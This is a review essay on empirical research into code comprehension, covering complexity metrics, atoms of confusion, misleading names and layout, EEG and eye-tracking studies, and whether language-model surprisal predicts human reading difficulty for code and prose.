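The most favourable evidence for a code metric comes from *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*, the 2020 meta-analysis by Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner. They gathered ten earlier studies, including the one on the 50 Java methods, with 427 snippets and about 24,000 human evaluations. Since nobody knew how the human measures related to one another, they analysed each kind separately:

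| Human measure | Studies | Snippets | Average correlation with Cognitive Complexity | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Time and correctness combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Rating (higher means easier) | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correctness | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |

All four averages have the expected sign, but the one for correctness is close to zero, and in at least one study people did clearly better on the more complex snippets. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers compensate for difficult code by spending longer on it, so the difficulty affects their times and not their answers. That would fit Arvan and colleagues' finding that the time students took to predict output matched expert judgment better than their correctness did.

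The meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.54 for time, compared with 0.11 for the best metric on the 50 Java methods. Much of this gap may come from how the correlations were calculated. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged over readers before computing each correlation, which removes most of the variation between people. They also converted Kendall correlations to Pearson's scale, where a Kendall correlation of about 0.36 becomes 0.54.

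It is also unclear how much of the 0.54 is due to complexity, because the meta-analysis doesn't check whether Cognitive Complexity predicts time better than line count does. It doesn't show whether the metric works for very complex code either, because only two of the ten studies included functions that score above 15, the level above which SonarSource's tool warns developers.

### A replication without the correlation

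A 2023 study by Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto used a more realistic task. Three Master's students in Italy repaired faulty methods from two Java libraries, and the researchers recorded how long each repair took. Finding the fault took nearly all of that time, so they treated repair time as a measure of understanding. They then built models to predict it from up to four code metrics, and most of the models had average errors of 27 to 32 percent.

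In *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* (2025), Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues gave the same 28 methods to seven Bachelor's students in Cyprus and found no correlation between any metric and repair time. Their two best models had errors of 42 and 48 percent, counting only successful repairs.

The times Kapitsaki and colleagues list for the 28 methods average 28 minutes, with a standard deviation of 12. If the times are roughly bell-shaped, always guessing the average would typically be wrong by nine or ten minutes, about a third of the average time. By this rough standard, the models from 2023 were only slightly better than guessing the average, and those from the replication were worse.

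Kapitsaki and colleagues blame the students' unequal skills. The three Italians had similar experience and performed alike, whereas among the Cypriots the slowest person often took nearly twice as long as the fastest to repair a method. The researchers also plotted the data on the 50 Java methods and found similarly large differences between readers. Their explanation is plausible, but it came after they had seen the results, and samples of three and seven people could easily disagree by chance. A better test would have many people of mixed skill repair every method, and then check whether the averages follow the metrics.

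### Why findings on length, names and comments conflict

Research on particular features of code is just as inconsistent. Chin and Holmes list studies in which longer code was harder to understand, others in which length made no difference, and one in which longer code was easier to understand. Some experiments found that the choice of names affects readability, but several found no effect. Börstler and Paech found that comments made code seem more readable without improving comprehension. A replication by Sampaio and colleagues found that comments improved comprehension but not readability.

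Some of the conflict comes from the statistics. Buse and Weimer had 120 students rate the readability of 100 snippets and concluded that long lines and many identifiers per line reduced readability the most. Posnett and colleagues reanalysed the same ratings and could predict them from the number of lines, the disorder of the tokens, and a measure of size based on operators and operands. A third analysis, by Mi and colleagues, picked out assignments and identifiers.

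Chin and Holmes's own data help explain how this can happen. They measured about 604,000 methods from 49 large open-source projects in five programming languages, and found that most metrics rise together with length. The number of lines accounts for 91 percent of the variation in the number of characters, 86 percent in the number of identifiers and 71 percent in cyclomatic complexity. When metrics overlap this much, a small change in the analysis can determine which of them seems to matter. Researchers can limit the overlap by choosing snippets of similar length, but then they can't learn much about the effect of length.

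Chin and Holmes also blame small samples. Short Java methods in their data average 235 characters with a standard deviation of 171, so the average of a random sample of 16 would typically be off by about 43 characters. Two studies could therefore use quite different code by chance. However, 16 is the most snippets any one participant read in the studies they reviewed, and the total in a study can be much higher. Scalabrino and colleagues used 50 methods, which reduces the typical error to about 24 characters.

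Counting studies on each side can also mislead, because some of them share data. Chin and Holmes report 109 participants for the two versions of the 50-method study, but this counts 46 people twice, because the 63 readers in the 2019 version include the 46 from 2017. Their table also lists Trockman and colleagues' reanalysis of data from the same 46 people as a separate study.

For comments, Chin and Holmes suggest a more specific explanation, that developers add them mainly where code is difficult. If so, commented code could be harder than average even though each comment helps, and a study that only compares existing code would find no benefit from comments, or even harm. Java methods with several comments average 27 lines, compared with 9.5 for methods with none, and commented methods tend to be more complex even among methods of equal length.

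This is plausible, but they didn't have anyone read code for their study. They assume that people understood all of it because each project reviews changes before accepting them, so they have no human measure of which methods were harder. They call the commented methods less comprehensible because those methods score higher on size and complexity, but the dispute is over whether such scores reflect how hard code is for people to understand.

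They did not measure the quality of names because they considered it too subjective to compare across projects. Their review points to one reason why experiments on names and comments disagree. Names and comments can carry the same information, so removing one may do little harm while the other remains. To keep the information equal, Nielebock and colleagues compared code that had comments but deliberately obscure names with code that had good names and no comments. That design can show which of the two helps more, but not how much either helps by itself.

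## Small rewrites that make code harder for people

In existing code, length, nesting, names and comments vary together, so a correlation can't show which of them made a method hard to understand. An experimenter can test one detail at a time by writing two versions of a program that differ only in that detail, then randomly assigning which version each person reads. Both versions do the same calculation, so the calculation can't explain why people make more mistakes on one of them. With enough readers, differences between people also even out, so the changed detail is the most likely cause.

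Each of these experiments compares one detail with one rewrite, usually in a program of a few lines, so it can't show how much of the difficulty of real code comes from that detail. A rewrite also often changes more than the experimenter intends. For instance, moving an operation to its own line makes the program longer.

### Nineteen patterns from an obfuscation contest

*Understanding misunderstandings in source code* (Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues, 2017) used such pairs to search for the smallest pieces of code that mislead people. The researchers counted a programmer as confused only if the programmer worked out the wrong output. They took candidates from winning entries in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, where people compete to write programs that are hard to read. Two researchers picked out 19 patterns that both found confusing. The team then prepared short examples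 of each pattern and rewrote each example without it. The snippets averaged four lines and had variables called `V1` and `V2`, so the names gave no hints about what the code did.

Gopstein and colleagues tested 19 short, valid code patterns against equivalent rewrites. Seventy-three people each predicted the output of 84 of the 126 snippets. Fifteen patterns raised the error rate significantly compared with their rewrites, by between 10 and 60 percentage points. The researchers call these patterns atoms of confusion. The other four, including pointer arithmetic, made almost no difference, even though pointers have a bad reputation. With 19 tests, a few patterns might appear significant by chance, but 12 of the 15 remain significant after the strict Bonferroni correction.

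Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, translated the 12 patterns that have a Java equivalent, added two about layout, and tested 132 computer science students. About 60 percent of those who gave their year of study were first-year students. In the table, the effect size in C is roughly the drop in the share of correct answers.

| Pattern | Example | Effect size in C | Wrong in Java with the pattern | Wrong in Java without it |
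|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual number notation | `013`, which means 11 | 0.60 | 80% | 45% |
| Logic as control flow | `V1 && F2();` | 0.41 | 81% | 29% |
| Post-increment | `V1 = V2++;` | 0.34 | 55% | 9% |
| Type conversion | `(double)(3/2)` | 0.29 | 57% | 5% |
| Conditional operator | `V2 = (V1==3)?2:V2;` | 0.23 | 21% | 0% |
| Pre-increment | `V1 = ++V2;` | 0.16 | 50% | 27% |
| Operator precedence | "and" and "or" without brackets | 0.14 | 22% | 3% |
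| Omitted braces | `if (V) F(); G();` | 0.14 | 41% | 13% |
| Reused variable | `argc = 7;` | 0.12 | 48% | 56% |
| Dead or repeated code | `V1 = 1; V1 = 2;` | 0.03 | 7% | 0% |
| Arithmetic as logic | `(V1-3) * (V2-4)` | 0.03 | 14% | 0% |
| Constant variable | `int V1 = 5;`, then print `V1` | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

Of the nine patterns here that confused people in C, six also had a significant effect in Java. The conditional operator and operator precedence had effects in the same direction as in C, but each had fewer than 60 answers. Only the reused variable had the opposite effect. The two experiments used different languages and different people, so this is good evidence that the larger effects are real.

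Langhout and Aniche report that students were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make mistakes on the seven patterns with significant effects, but these figures are odds ratios, not ratios of error rates. For post-increment, the odds ratio is 13, while the error rate is about six times as high. The largest effect in C partly measures whether people know a rule. Replacing `013` with `11` shows them the answer directly, while the original misleads anyone who hasn't learned that a leading zero means base eight.

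Gopstein and colleagues then tested whether atoms matter in longer programs. They took four contest-winning programs, tidied the layout and names, and made one version of each with the atoms and one without. Among 43 people, those who read a version without atoms were five times as likely to get the whole output right and gave up a quarter as often. Because the researchers removed all the atoms at once, the result doesn't show which ones made the programs harder to understand. Ordinary code also has far fewer atoms than these programs did.

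People are not good at noticing which patterns mislead them. Langhout and Aniche also showed students both versions of the code side by side and asked which was more confusing. For arithmetic used as logic, students chose the version with the pattern in 30 of 42 answers, although it caused few mistakes. For type conversion, they chose it in only 8 of 28 answers, although more than half of the earlier answers had been wrong.

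### One increment, traced by hand

Post-increment shows how little code it takes to mislead someone. Bergum, Maurer and colleagues, in *Unexpected but Informative*, give this example:

```java
int V1 = 2;
int R = 3 + V1++;
```

The expression `V1++` adds 1 to `V1`, but its value is what `V1` held before the increase. Here that is 2, so `R` is 3 + 2, or 5, and `V1` ends up as 3. A reader who thinks the increase comes first computes 3 + 3 and answers 6, which would be correct for `++V1`. The clean version has `R = 3 + V1;` on one line and `V1++;` on the next, so the reader doesn't need to know whether `V1++` gives the old or the new value.

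People usually seem to go wrong by confusing pre-increment with post-increment. This confusion accounted for most of the explanations given with wrong answers on two of Langhout and Aniche's post-increment snippets. Almost everyone recognised the operator, but they did not firmly remember whether it gives the old value or the new one.

However, people sometimes give wrong answers for reasons the experimenter didn't intend. Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, had 14 programmers talk through eight C snippets each. The programmers made 17 mistakes, all on snippets that the researchers had written to be confusing, but something other than the intended pattern caused or helped cause seven of them. Two students got `0 && 1 || 2` wrong, which was supposed to test operator precedence. One didn't know that C treats the number 2 as true, and the other thought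 that a condition had to contain a variable.

People also got answers right for the wrong reasons. One professional believed that "and" and "or" have equal precedence and that C evaluates them from left to right. That gives the correct result on this snippet but would not on `2 || 1 && 0`. Scoring only the output therefore misses some misunderstandings and attributes others to the wrong pattern. The pairs still show that a rewrite helps, but they are less reliable evidence of why.

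The five students got 14 of their 40 answers wrong, while the nine professionals got only 3 of 72 wrong. If that gap is typical, atoms are mostly a problem for less experienced readers.

### Programs that break an expectation

Some mistakes come from knowing the language well and expecting code to follow its usual form. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) asked 162 people to predict the exact output of ten small Python programs. Each program had two or three versions of similar length and complexity, and each person saw one version of each program. Participants had two years of Python experience on average, and those with more experience generally gave better answers.

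The simplest program had a loop with two print statements, and one version separated them with two blank lines, in essence like this:

```python
for i in range(1, 5):
    print "The count is", i

    print "Done counting"
```

Python decides what belongs to a loop by indentation and ignores blank lines, so this code prints "Done counting" four times. Without blank lines before the second statement, 15 percent of answers treated it as outside the loop. With them, 59 percent did, and more experienced programmers were not significantly less likely to make this mistake. Programmers use blank lines to separate blocks, so the gap looked like the end of the loop.

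People also spent less time on the version that misled them, an average of 56 seconds compared with 67 for the other version. Hansen and colleagues don't report this difference as significant, and the wrong answer is quicker to write out. Still, ranking the two versions by time would make the misleading one look easier.

On two programs, more experienced participants did worse. One program filtered a list `x`, printed the result, did the same with a list `y`, and finally printed the numbers that the lists had in common. The last step used the original lists, so the right answer was [8, 9, 0]. But 22 percent of participants answered [8], which is what the filtered lists have in common, and those with more Python experience were more likely to do so. One participant explained that using the filtered lists had seemed the logical next step. Hansen and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers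 expect later steps to build on earlier ones. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because both versions of the program compared the original lists after the filtering. A version that compared them before the filtering would have tested it.

In the other program, `+` first added numbers and then joined the strings "5" and "3" into "53". Compared with a version that multiplied the numbers, this one slowed experienced programmers down more than beginners, probably because real programs tend to use an operator the same way several times in a row. It did not make the experienced programmers less accurate.

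Experience helped with other surprises. Beginners took longer when functions appeared out of the order in which the program used them, but experienced readers were less affected, perhaps because real code is often arranged this way. So knowing that code is unusual in general isn't enough to predict how hard it will be to read, because the same arrangement can surprise one reader and be routine for another.

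Breaking an expectation didn't always make code harder to understand either. One program computed a factorial and a sum, and the researchers predicted that experienced people would be misled when the starting values were wrong for those calculations. But people did worst on the conventional version, because it required more calculation. They had to work out 1 × 2 × 3 × 4, whereas one of the odd versions started the product at zero, so it stayed zero.

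### Names and the two channels of code

Another of Hansen and colleagues' programs misled people through its function names. One of its two functions was this:

```python
def twice(num):
    num = num * 2
```

The other, `add_1`, added 1 in the same way. The program set `added` to 4, called `add_1` and then `twice` on it, repeated both calls, and printed `added`. The output is 4 because each function changes only its own copy of the number and returns nothing. Around half of the participants got this wrong. The typical mistake was 22, which is the result of following the function names: 4, 5, 10, 11, 22. More experienced Python programmers were less likely to give that answer.

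*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) offers a general account of why this happens. It describes code as having two channels. The algorithmic channel is the instructions the computer executes. The natural language channel is mainly names and comments, which the computer ignores but people read. Working through instructions is slow, so people rely on names as beacons.

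In their notation, a reader of a program text *l* forms a probability distribution p(m | l) over possible meanings *m*. For the computer, one meaning has a probability of 1. A person guesses from both channels, so clear names and familiar constructions raise the probability of the right meaning, and odd ones lower it. When the channels conflict, as with `twice` above or an outdated comment, a reader can be confident but wrong. Casalnuovo and colleagues present this as a theory and didn't test it on readers. It fits the atoms, though, because variables called `V1` and `V2` give people little to go on besides the instructions, which they execute inaccurately.

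Indentation doesn't affect how Java code runs, but people rely on it to read the code. The students in Langhout and Aniche's study got 17 of 33 answers wrong when a snippet had neither indentation nor braces to mark its blocks. When a snippet had braces but bad indentation, they got only 2 of 33 wrong.

Real names can mislead without anyone intending it. Avidan and Feitelson showed people six functions from utility libraries, either with their original variable names or with the names replaced by a, b, c and so on. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* reports that some of the original names were worse than the letters. The developers presumably thought they had chosen well. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) notes that people name things differently even in identical circumstances, which is one reason this can happen.

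A larger experiment found that names had little effect on accuracy. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) gave 50 undergraduates 12 output-prediction questions each, on short Python and JavaScript functions. Students got 40 percent right on the original code, 39 percent with uninformative names, and 38 percent with misleading names taken from other projects. Scrambling the control flow reduced accuracy to 34 percent, and replacing the names as well reduced it to 31 percent. In Python, students did at least as well on some renamed versions as on the originals.

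With about 120 answers per version, even the drop from 40 to 31 percent could be due to chance. The effect on time was larger. Students averaged 140 seconds on the original code and about a minute more on the altered versions. Apparently, they could make up for the loss of good names by tracing the code more slowly.

Two design choices probably made names look less important than they are. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the function name with `myFunct` in every version except the misleading one, so even the "original" code lacked its most informative name. They also drew the misleading names at random from a pool on a single topic. They renamed a Fibonacci-like function `smoothArea`, for example, which is wrong but doesn't suggest any particular wrong answer. Names such as `add_1` and `twice` are more likely to mislead people because they fit the code closely enough to be believable.

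### A brain response to confusing code

Errors and times show that a pattern caused trouble, but not what happened when the reader reached it. In *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity*, Bergum, Maurer and colleagues (2026) tried to find out with electroencephalography (EEG), which records small voltages from electrodes on the scalp. They adapted 72 pairs of confusing and clean snippets from Langhout and Aniche. Each of 24 programmers read one snippet from each pair, 36 confusing and 36 clean, and worked out the final value of a variable.

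| | Clean | Confusing |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 11.2 seconds | 12.2 seconds |
| Correct answers | 88% | 70% |
| Rated easy | 86% | 82% |

People were 18 percentage points less accurate on confusing code than on the clearer versions, but they took only about a second longer and called it easy nearly as often. Many of those who misread an atom of confusion evidently neither slowed down nor felt that anything was wrong. Time was the best measure of difficulty for Arvan and colleagues' eight methods, but correctness seems to be a better measure for small confusing patterns like these.

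To find a brain response in noisy EEG data, researchers average many recordings aligned to the same event. In language studies, that event is often the appearance of a single word. But people jump around in code, and the time they took to first look at the critical part ranged from almost nothing to many seconds after the snippet appeared. Bergum and colleagues therefore tracked eye movements and aligned the recordings to the moment people first looked at the atom or its clean equivalent. When they aligned them to the snippet's appearance instead, they found no significant difference between the two versions.

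Research on how people read sentences suggested which brain responses to look for. A word that makes no sense in context, as in "I take coffee with cream and dog", produces a negative voltage called the N400 after about 400 milliseconds. A grammatical error, or a sentence that the reader has to parse again, tends to produce a later positive voltage called the P600 towards the back of the head. An unexpected but plausible word can produce a late positive voltage towards the front. An example is "collection" in "He bought her a pearl necklace for her collection", where most people expect "birthday".

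Confusing code produced this last kind of response, the late frontal positivity. Between 390 and 660 milliseconds after people first looked at the atom, the voltage was higher than for clean code, most clearly at the front of the head. Bergum and colleagues interpret this as a sign that readers met something valid but unexpected, recalled the rule that applies, and updated their picture of what the program was doing.

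The evidence for the response itself is modest. The researchers ran one test for higher voltages and another for lower ones, each at the 5 percent level. The p-value for higher voltages was 0.031, slightly above the 0.025 cutoff that a two-sided test would require. Eye movements might also contribute to the response. People's first look at the critical part lasted 649 milliseconds on average in clean code and 805 in confusing code, so people reading clean code may more often have been looking elsewhere by the end of the window.

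The interpretation is even less certain, since a similar voltage doesn't prove a similar mental process. Bergum and colleagues predict that the response should be absent when a reader fails to resolve the uncertainty. Finding the response in those cases would count against their interpretation, but they leave that test to later work. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) compares human responses to such code with those of language models.

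### Common code that people still misread

Atoms are common outside contests. In *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects*, Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues (2018) found millions of them in 14 large C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel, or about one for every 23 lines. Studies disagree about whether they cause bugs in practice. Some studies of Java projects link them to code with more bugs, while *Studying and Improving Code Understandability through Atoms of Confusion* reports that they generally made no difference. These studies compare existing code, so code with atoms may also differ in other ways from code without them, a problem that paired versions avoid.

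Hidden changes of state have the strongest support among the causes of difficulty that the paired experiments point to. An expression such as `V1++` looks like a value but also changes a variable, and `V1 && F2();` looks like a test but is a function call that runs only if `V1` is true. Both caused large increases in errors in two languages. Broken expectations also have good support, especially from the blank lines in the loop, but their effect depends on what a reader is used to. The evidence on misleading names is more mixed. Names can clearly lead people to a wrong answer when they fit the code closely, but replacing names wholesale mostly slowed students down.

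Atoms are common, which complicates Bergum and colleagues' explanation that people misread them partly because they are rare. Post-increment is one of the most familiar operations in C and Java, but it usually stands alone, as in the `i++` of a `for` loop. There it doesn't matter whether the expression gives the old value or the new one, so a programmer can write it for years without having to learn the rule.

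## Does code that surprises a model slow people down?

Researchers can use a language model's surprisal to test whether unexpected code is harder to read. The hypothesis comes from surprisal theory, which Hale (2001) and Levy (2008) developed for ordinary language. According to the theory, the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. After "I took my dog to the", most people expect "park", so "circus" should take longer to read. Since surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, each halving of that probability should add the same amount of reading time, whether it falls from 1/2 to 1/4 or from 1/200 to 1/400.

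Experiments on prose support this, although the effect is small. *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function* (Goodkind and Bicknell, 2018) analysed nearly 290,000 eye-movement measurements from ten people reading newspaper editorials. A tenfold drop in a word's probability added about 3 milliseconds to the time people spent on that word and about 4 to the time they spent on the next.

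The effect could be stronger in code than in prose, because code is more repetitive and an unusual form may stand out more. But it could also be weaker, because people reading code spend much of their time working out values, and a multiplication takes the same arithmetic however predictable it is.

### Sixty-four pairs of lines

In *Does Surprisal Predict Code Comprehension Difficulty?* (2020), Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan tested the hypothesis with pairs of lines that do the same thing but differ in surprisal. They trained a small, two-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on 21 popular Java projects. They then took lines from nine other projects and rewrote each in one of four ways: swapping the two sides of an addition or multiplication (`a * b` became `b * a`), flipping a comparison (`a <= b` became `b >= a`), adding unnecessary parentheses,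 or removing them.

From these they chose 16 pairs for each kind of rewrite, favouring pairs with a large difference in surprisal. The rewrite was more surprising than the original in half of the pairs and less surprising in the other half. If people simply did better on code as its developers wrote it, that would therefore not show up as an effect of surprisal. This is one of the pairs, with the values that readers saw:

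```java
int width = 7;
int x = 3;

if (x >= width / 3 * 2) {   // original
if (x >= 2 * width / 3) {   // rewritten
```

Both conditions are false. The researchers ran every pair to check that the answers matched, but this pair matches only for some values, because Java drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers. With a `width` of 8 and an `x` of 4, the original is true and the rewritten line is false. Readers of one version also have to divide 7 by 3, while readers of the other divide 14 by 3. So in at least some pairs, the arithmetic changed along with the surprisal.

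The participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. People made 343 attempts at a three-question Java test, and 116 people finished the experiment. The analysis includes the 111 who got at least 20 of the 32 main questions right. They reported about ten years of Java experience on average. Each person saw one version of code from each of 32 pairs and worked out a number, a true-or-false value, or how many times a loop would run.

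People took an average of 21.8 seconds to finish answering on the less surprising versions and 23.3 seconds on the more surprising ones. Casalnuovo and colleagues also recorded when people first touched the answer box or buttons, and looked separately at questions with typed answers, which are harder to guess than true-or-false questions. Converted to percentages, with 95 percent credible intervals in brackets, their estimates are:

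| Effect of the more surprising version | All questions | Typed answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the last action | +7% (+2 to +13) | +15% (+7 to +23) |
| Time until the first action | +6% (0 to +12) | +13% (+1 to +26) |
| Odds of a correct answer | −19% (−43 to +16) | −31% (−58 to +12) |

The effect on total answer time is fairly convincing. The larger effect for typed answers is less convincing, because the researchers split the questions by type only after noticing that the results differed between the two types. For true-or-false questions alone, surprisal had no significant effect.

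In the experiment, people tended to be less accurate on the more surprising versions, but the interval is wide and also includes higher accuracy. Casalnuovo and colleagues call the result suggestive but not conclusive. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* nevertheless cites the experiment as having found lower accuracy on code with higher perplexity.

Individual pairs varied far more than the averages suggest. Changing `hours * 60 * 60` to `60 * hours * 60` raised surprisal and added 22.5 seconds to the median answer time. The pair that most strongly contradicted the hypothesis on answer time used the loop condition `i < _maxfev && step >= minStep`. Putting parentheses around the second comparison raised surprisal, yet people answered 26.1 seconds faster. The largest contrary result for accuracy also involved parentheses. Removing them from the division in `(2.0 / sampleSize)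 * (prediction - lb)` lowered surprisal, but the share of people who evaluated the expression correctly fell from 93 to 57 percent.

Only about 28 people saw each version, so the most extreme of the 64 differences are probably partly due to chance. The same explanation may also account for both contrary cases. Parentheses that the computer doesn't need can save a reader from remembering which operation comes first, and unclear precedence is one of the atoms of confusion. A model that has learned how developers usually write such lines may assign these helpful parentheses a low probability.

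### Eye movements over two short programs

If surprising tokens cause the delay, people should look at them for longer. Dodd, Reese and Morgan (2024) tested this with existing eye-tracking recordings in *Investigating the Relationship Between Surprisal and Processing in Programming Languages*. Eleven research teams had asked 216 people to read two programs of 11 to 22 lines and answer a multiple-choice question about the output of each. Dodd and colleagues used the Java recordings that were good enough to show which token a person was looking at and excluded people with no programming experience, which left 253 trials from 147 people. They took surprisal values from Codex, an OpenAI model based on GPT-3 and trained on both source code and ordinary text.

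They analysed the length of the first look at a token, the time spent there before moving on, and the total time over all visits. They also recorded whether people skipped the token and whether their eyes jumped from it back to an earlier part of the program (a regression). In prose, people look longer at surprising words and make more regressions from them, perhaps to check what they have just read.

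Surprisal had no significant effect on any of the three durations. The kind of token mattered more. People spent an average of 561 milliseconds on names and other tokens that carry content, compared with 328 on tokens such as keywords, although the content tokens were also slightly longer.

People were less likely to look back (make a regression) from a surprising token than from a predictable one, which is the opposite of what was predicted. On the first visit to a token, each extra unit of surprisal lowered the odds of a regression by about 9 percent. The result for all visits points the same way, but the published table seems to contain a misprint, because the estimate of 0.03 lies outside its interval of −0.16 to −0.04.

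Dodd and colleagues suggest that readers may need to see what follows a surprising token before they look back. Someone who meets `1 + i` instead of the usual `i + 1` might read to the end of the expression first. A simpler explanation is the token's position. Surprisal tends to be high at the start of a program because the model has little context there, and readers have little earlier code to look back at. The statistical analysis controlled for each token's length but not its position, so it can't rule this out.

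### Slower answers without longer looks

The two results are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. Casalnuovo and colleagues timed the entire answer, including the mental arithmetic, while Dodd and colleagues timed how long people's eyes rested on a token. Someone who hesitates over an oddly ordered multiplication may spend a little longer on everything in the line, or may stop reading to calculate. Neither would necessarily make them look longer at the token to which the model assigned a low probability.

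Surprisal is also computed as if the reader had seen everything before the token and nothing after it, which is roughly true of prose but often false of code. People in the eye-tracking data never looked at 54 percent of the tokens, and 24 percent of their looks ended with a jump backwards, compared with 10 to 15 percent in English prose. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, similarly note that models of text reading assume eye-movement patterns that do not occur over code. Someone who jumps to a line from further down the program has already seen code that Codex was not given when it computed the probability, and may have skipped code that it was given. A single-line task leaves much less room for this mismatch.

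The eye-tracking data are also a weak test. A token has the same surprisal for every reader, so recruiting more readers doesn't add tokens, and all the tokens came from two short programs. Dodd and colleagues point out that the programs were simple and that surprisal varied little within them. The readers' heads were also free to move, which made it harder to tell which token they were looking at. Even the estimated effect of content tokens on total looking time was uncertain by about 40 milliseconds in either direction, so an effect of a few milliseconds, like the one in prose, could easily go unnoticed.

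The result for regressions is harder to attribute to a lack of data, because the effect is in the opposite direction from the one expected. Even if position explains it, the result is a reason not to treat a backward glance in code as a sign of confusion.

The paired lines are the better evidence because they hold most of the calculation constant. They support only the claim that when two versions of a line do the same thing, people take slightly longer on the one that surprises the model more. They don't show that surprisal can rank different functions by difficulty, because differences in what the functions do could easily outweigh a 7 percent effect. They also don't show that surprisal can locate the token that causes trouble. The eye-tracking study came closer to testing that and found no support for it.

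### Better models, then larger ones

Each of these experiments took surprisal from a single model, and research on prose suggests that the choice of model matters. Goodkind and Bicknell compared seven models. Four were n-gram models, which estimate the next word by counting how often it has followed the previous few words. One was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, and two combined the LSTM with the best n-gram model. They measured how much each model's surprisal improved predictions of reading times that already used word length and frequency.

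Models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Perplexity fell from 291 for the simplest model to 73 for the best, while the improvement in fit rose from 151 to 284 units of log-likelihood. A straight line through the seven points accounted for 94 percent of the variation. The LSTM was an exception, since it had a much lower perplexity than the best n-gram model (113 against 169) but predicted reading times hardly any better. Even so, it would have been reasonable to expect further improvements in models to improve their predictions of reading times.

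The opposite happened with large transformers. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It used the same newspaper recordings and a second dataset in which 181 people read stories one word at a time. In every family, the smallest model's surprisal predicted reading times best, and the fit worsened with each increase in size. The trend was significant in five of the six combinations of family and dataset.

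Oh and Schuler suggest that the two findings describe different stages of the same trend. The models in the earlier studies were so limited that better prediction brought them closer to human readers, while the large transformers were past the point where this was true. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), they systematically varied model size and the amount of training data. Most models of a modern size fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, then began to diverge from human readers. Goodkind and Bicknell had trained their models on about 0.8 billion words, which fits this account.

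The amount of training data does not explain everything, however. In the 2022 comparison, OPT models fitted reading times better than GPT-2 models of similar size, despite training on roughly 12 times as much text. The two families also trained on different text, so this is weaker evidence than the later study, but it suggests two billion tokens is more a rough guide than a fixed limit.

### Does the pattern extend to the brain?

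*Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2025) compared surprisal with brain activity instead of reading time. It used data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Across 17 models and two datasets, surprisal from the models that predicted text better was again a worse match for the human data.

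Other researchers had reached the opposite conclusion using a model's internal vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each word inside the network, instead of its surprisal. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) argues that those comparisons had a statistical flaw. Larger models have longer vectors, which give the researcher more numbers to fit to the human data, and the extra numbers can improve the fit even if they have nothing to do with how people read.

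Lin and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing trained models with untrained copies that had the same structure but random weights. The untrained copies also tended to predict human data better as they grew. The researchers measured the benefit of training by subtracting the untrained model's score from the trained model's, using five sets of human data and four depths in the network. This benefit shrank significantly with model size in 14 of the 20 cases. On most of the datasets, it fell to zero at a few billion parameters.

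This result undermines the argument that larger models match people better because they have learned more about language. Before the subtraction, the vectors of trained models usually predicted human data better as the models grew, so the result doesn't show that large trained models' vectors are worse predictors in absolute terms. The 20 cases are also less persuasive than 20 separate experiments, because four come from each dataset.

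*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct challenge. It found that surprisal computed from the predictions of a model's intermediate layers fits human data better than surprisal computed from its final output. If that holds generally, the problem may lie in a large model's last layers, and predictions from a strong model's intermediate layers might work as well as a weak model's final output.

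### Words that people do not see coming

The leading explanation for the trend is that large models predict rare words too well. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data* (2024), Oh, Yue and Schuler divided the words in four sets of reading data into five groups by frequency. Larger models did worst, compared with smaller ones, on the rarest fifth. The larger models gave rare words much lower surprisal than small models did, and so underestimated how long people would take to read them.

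Suppose people take longer to read an unusual technical term than the word "said". A small model might give the term a probability of 1/256 and "said" a probability of 1/4, so their surprisals are 8 bits and 2 bits. A larger model trained on many texts about the subject might give both words a probability of 1/4. It predicts the text better, but its surprisal is the same for both words, so it no longer shows which one slows people down.

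Oh and colleagues tracked this in a family of models whose makers had saved copies throughout training. Models of all sizes first learned to predict common words. For roughly the first two billion tokens, learning rarer words improved the match with human reading times. After that, the models kept getting better at rare words, the larger ones fastest, but the match got worse. When the researchers cut the available context to the last few dozen words or fewer, the larger models lost more of their advantage, which suggests they had been using connections to much earlier text that small models missed.

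Knowledge that people lack may not be the whole explanation. In one of Oh and Schuler's examples, a large model is almost certain that "Presley" will follow "Elvis", but many people would be too. They may still read the name slowly because it brings associations to mind, as earlier research on famous names suggests. If so, a small model gets the reading time right only because it fails to predict a word that people expect.

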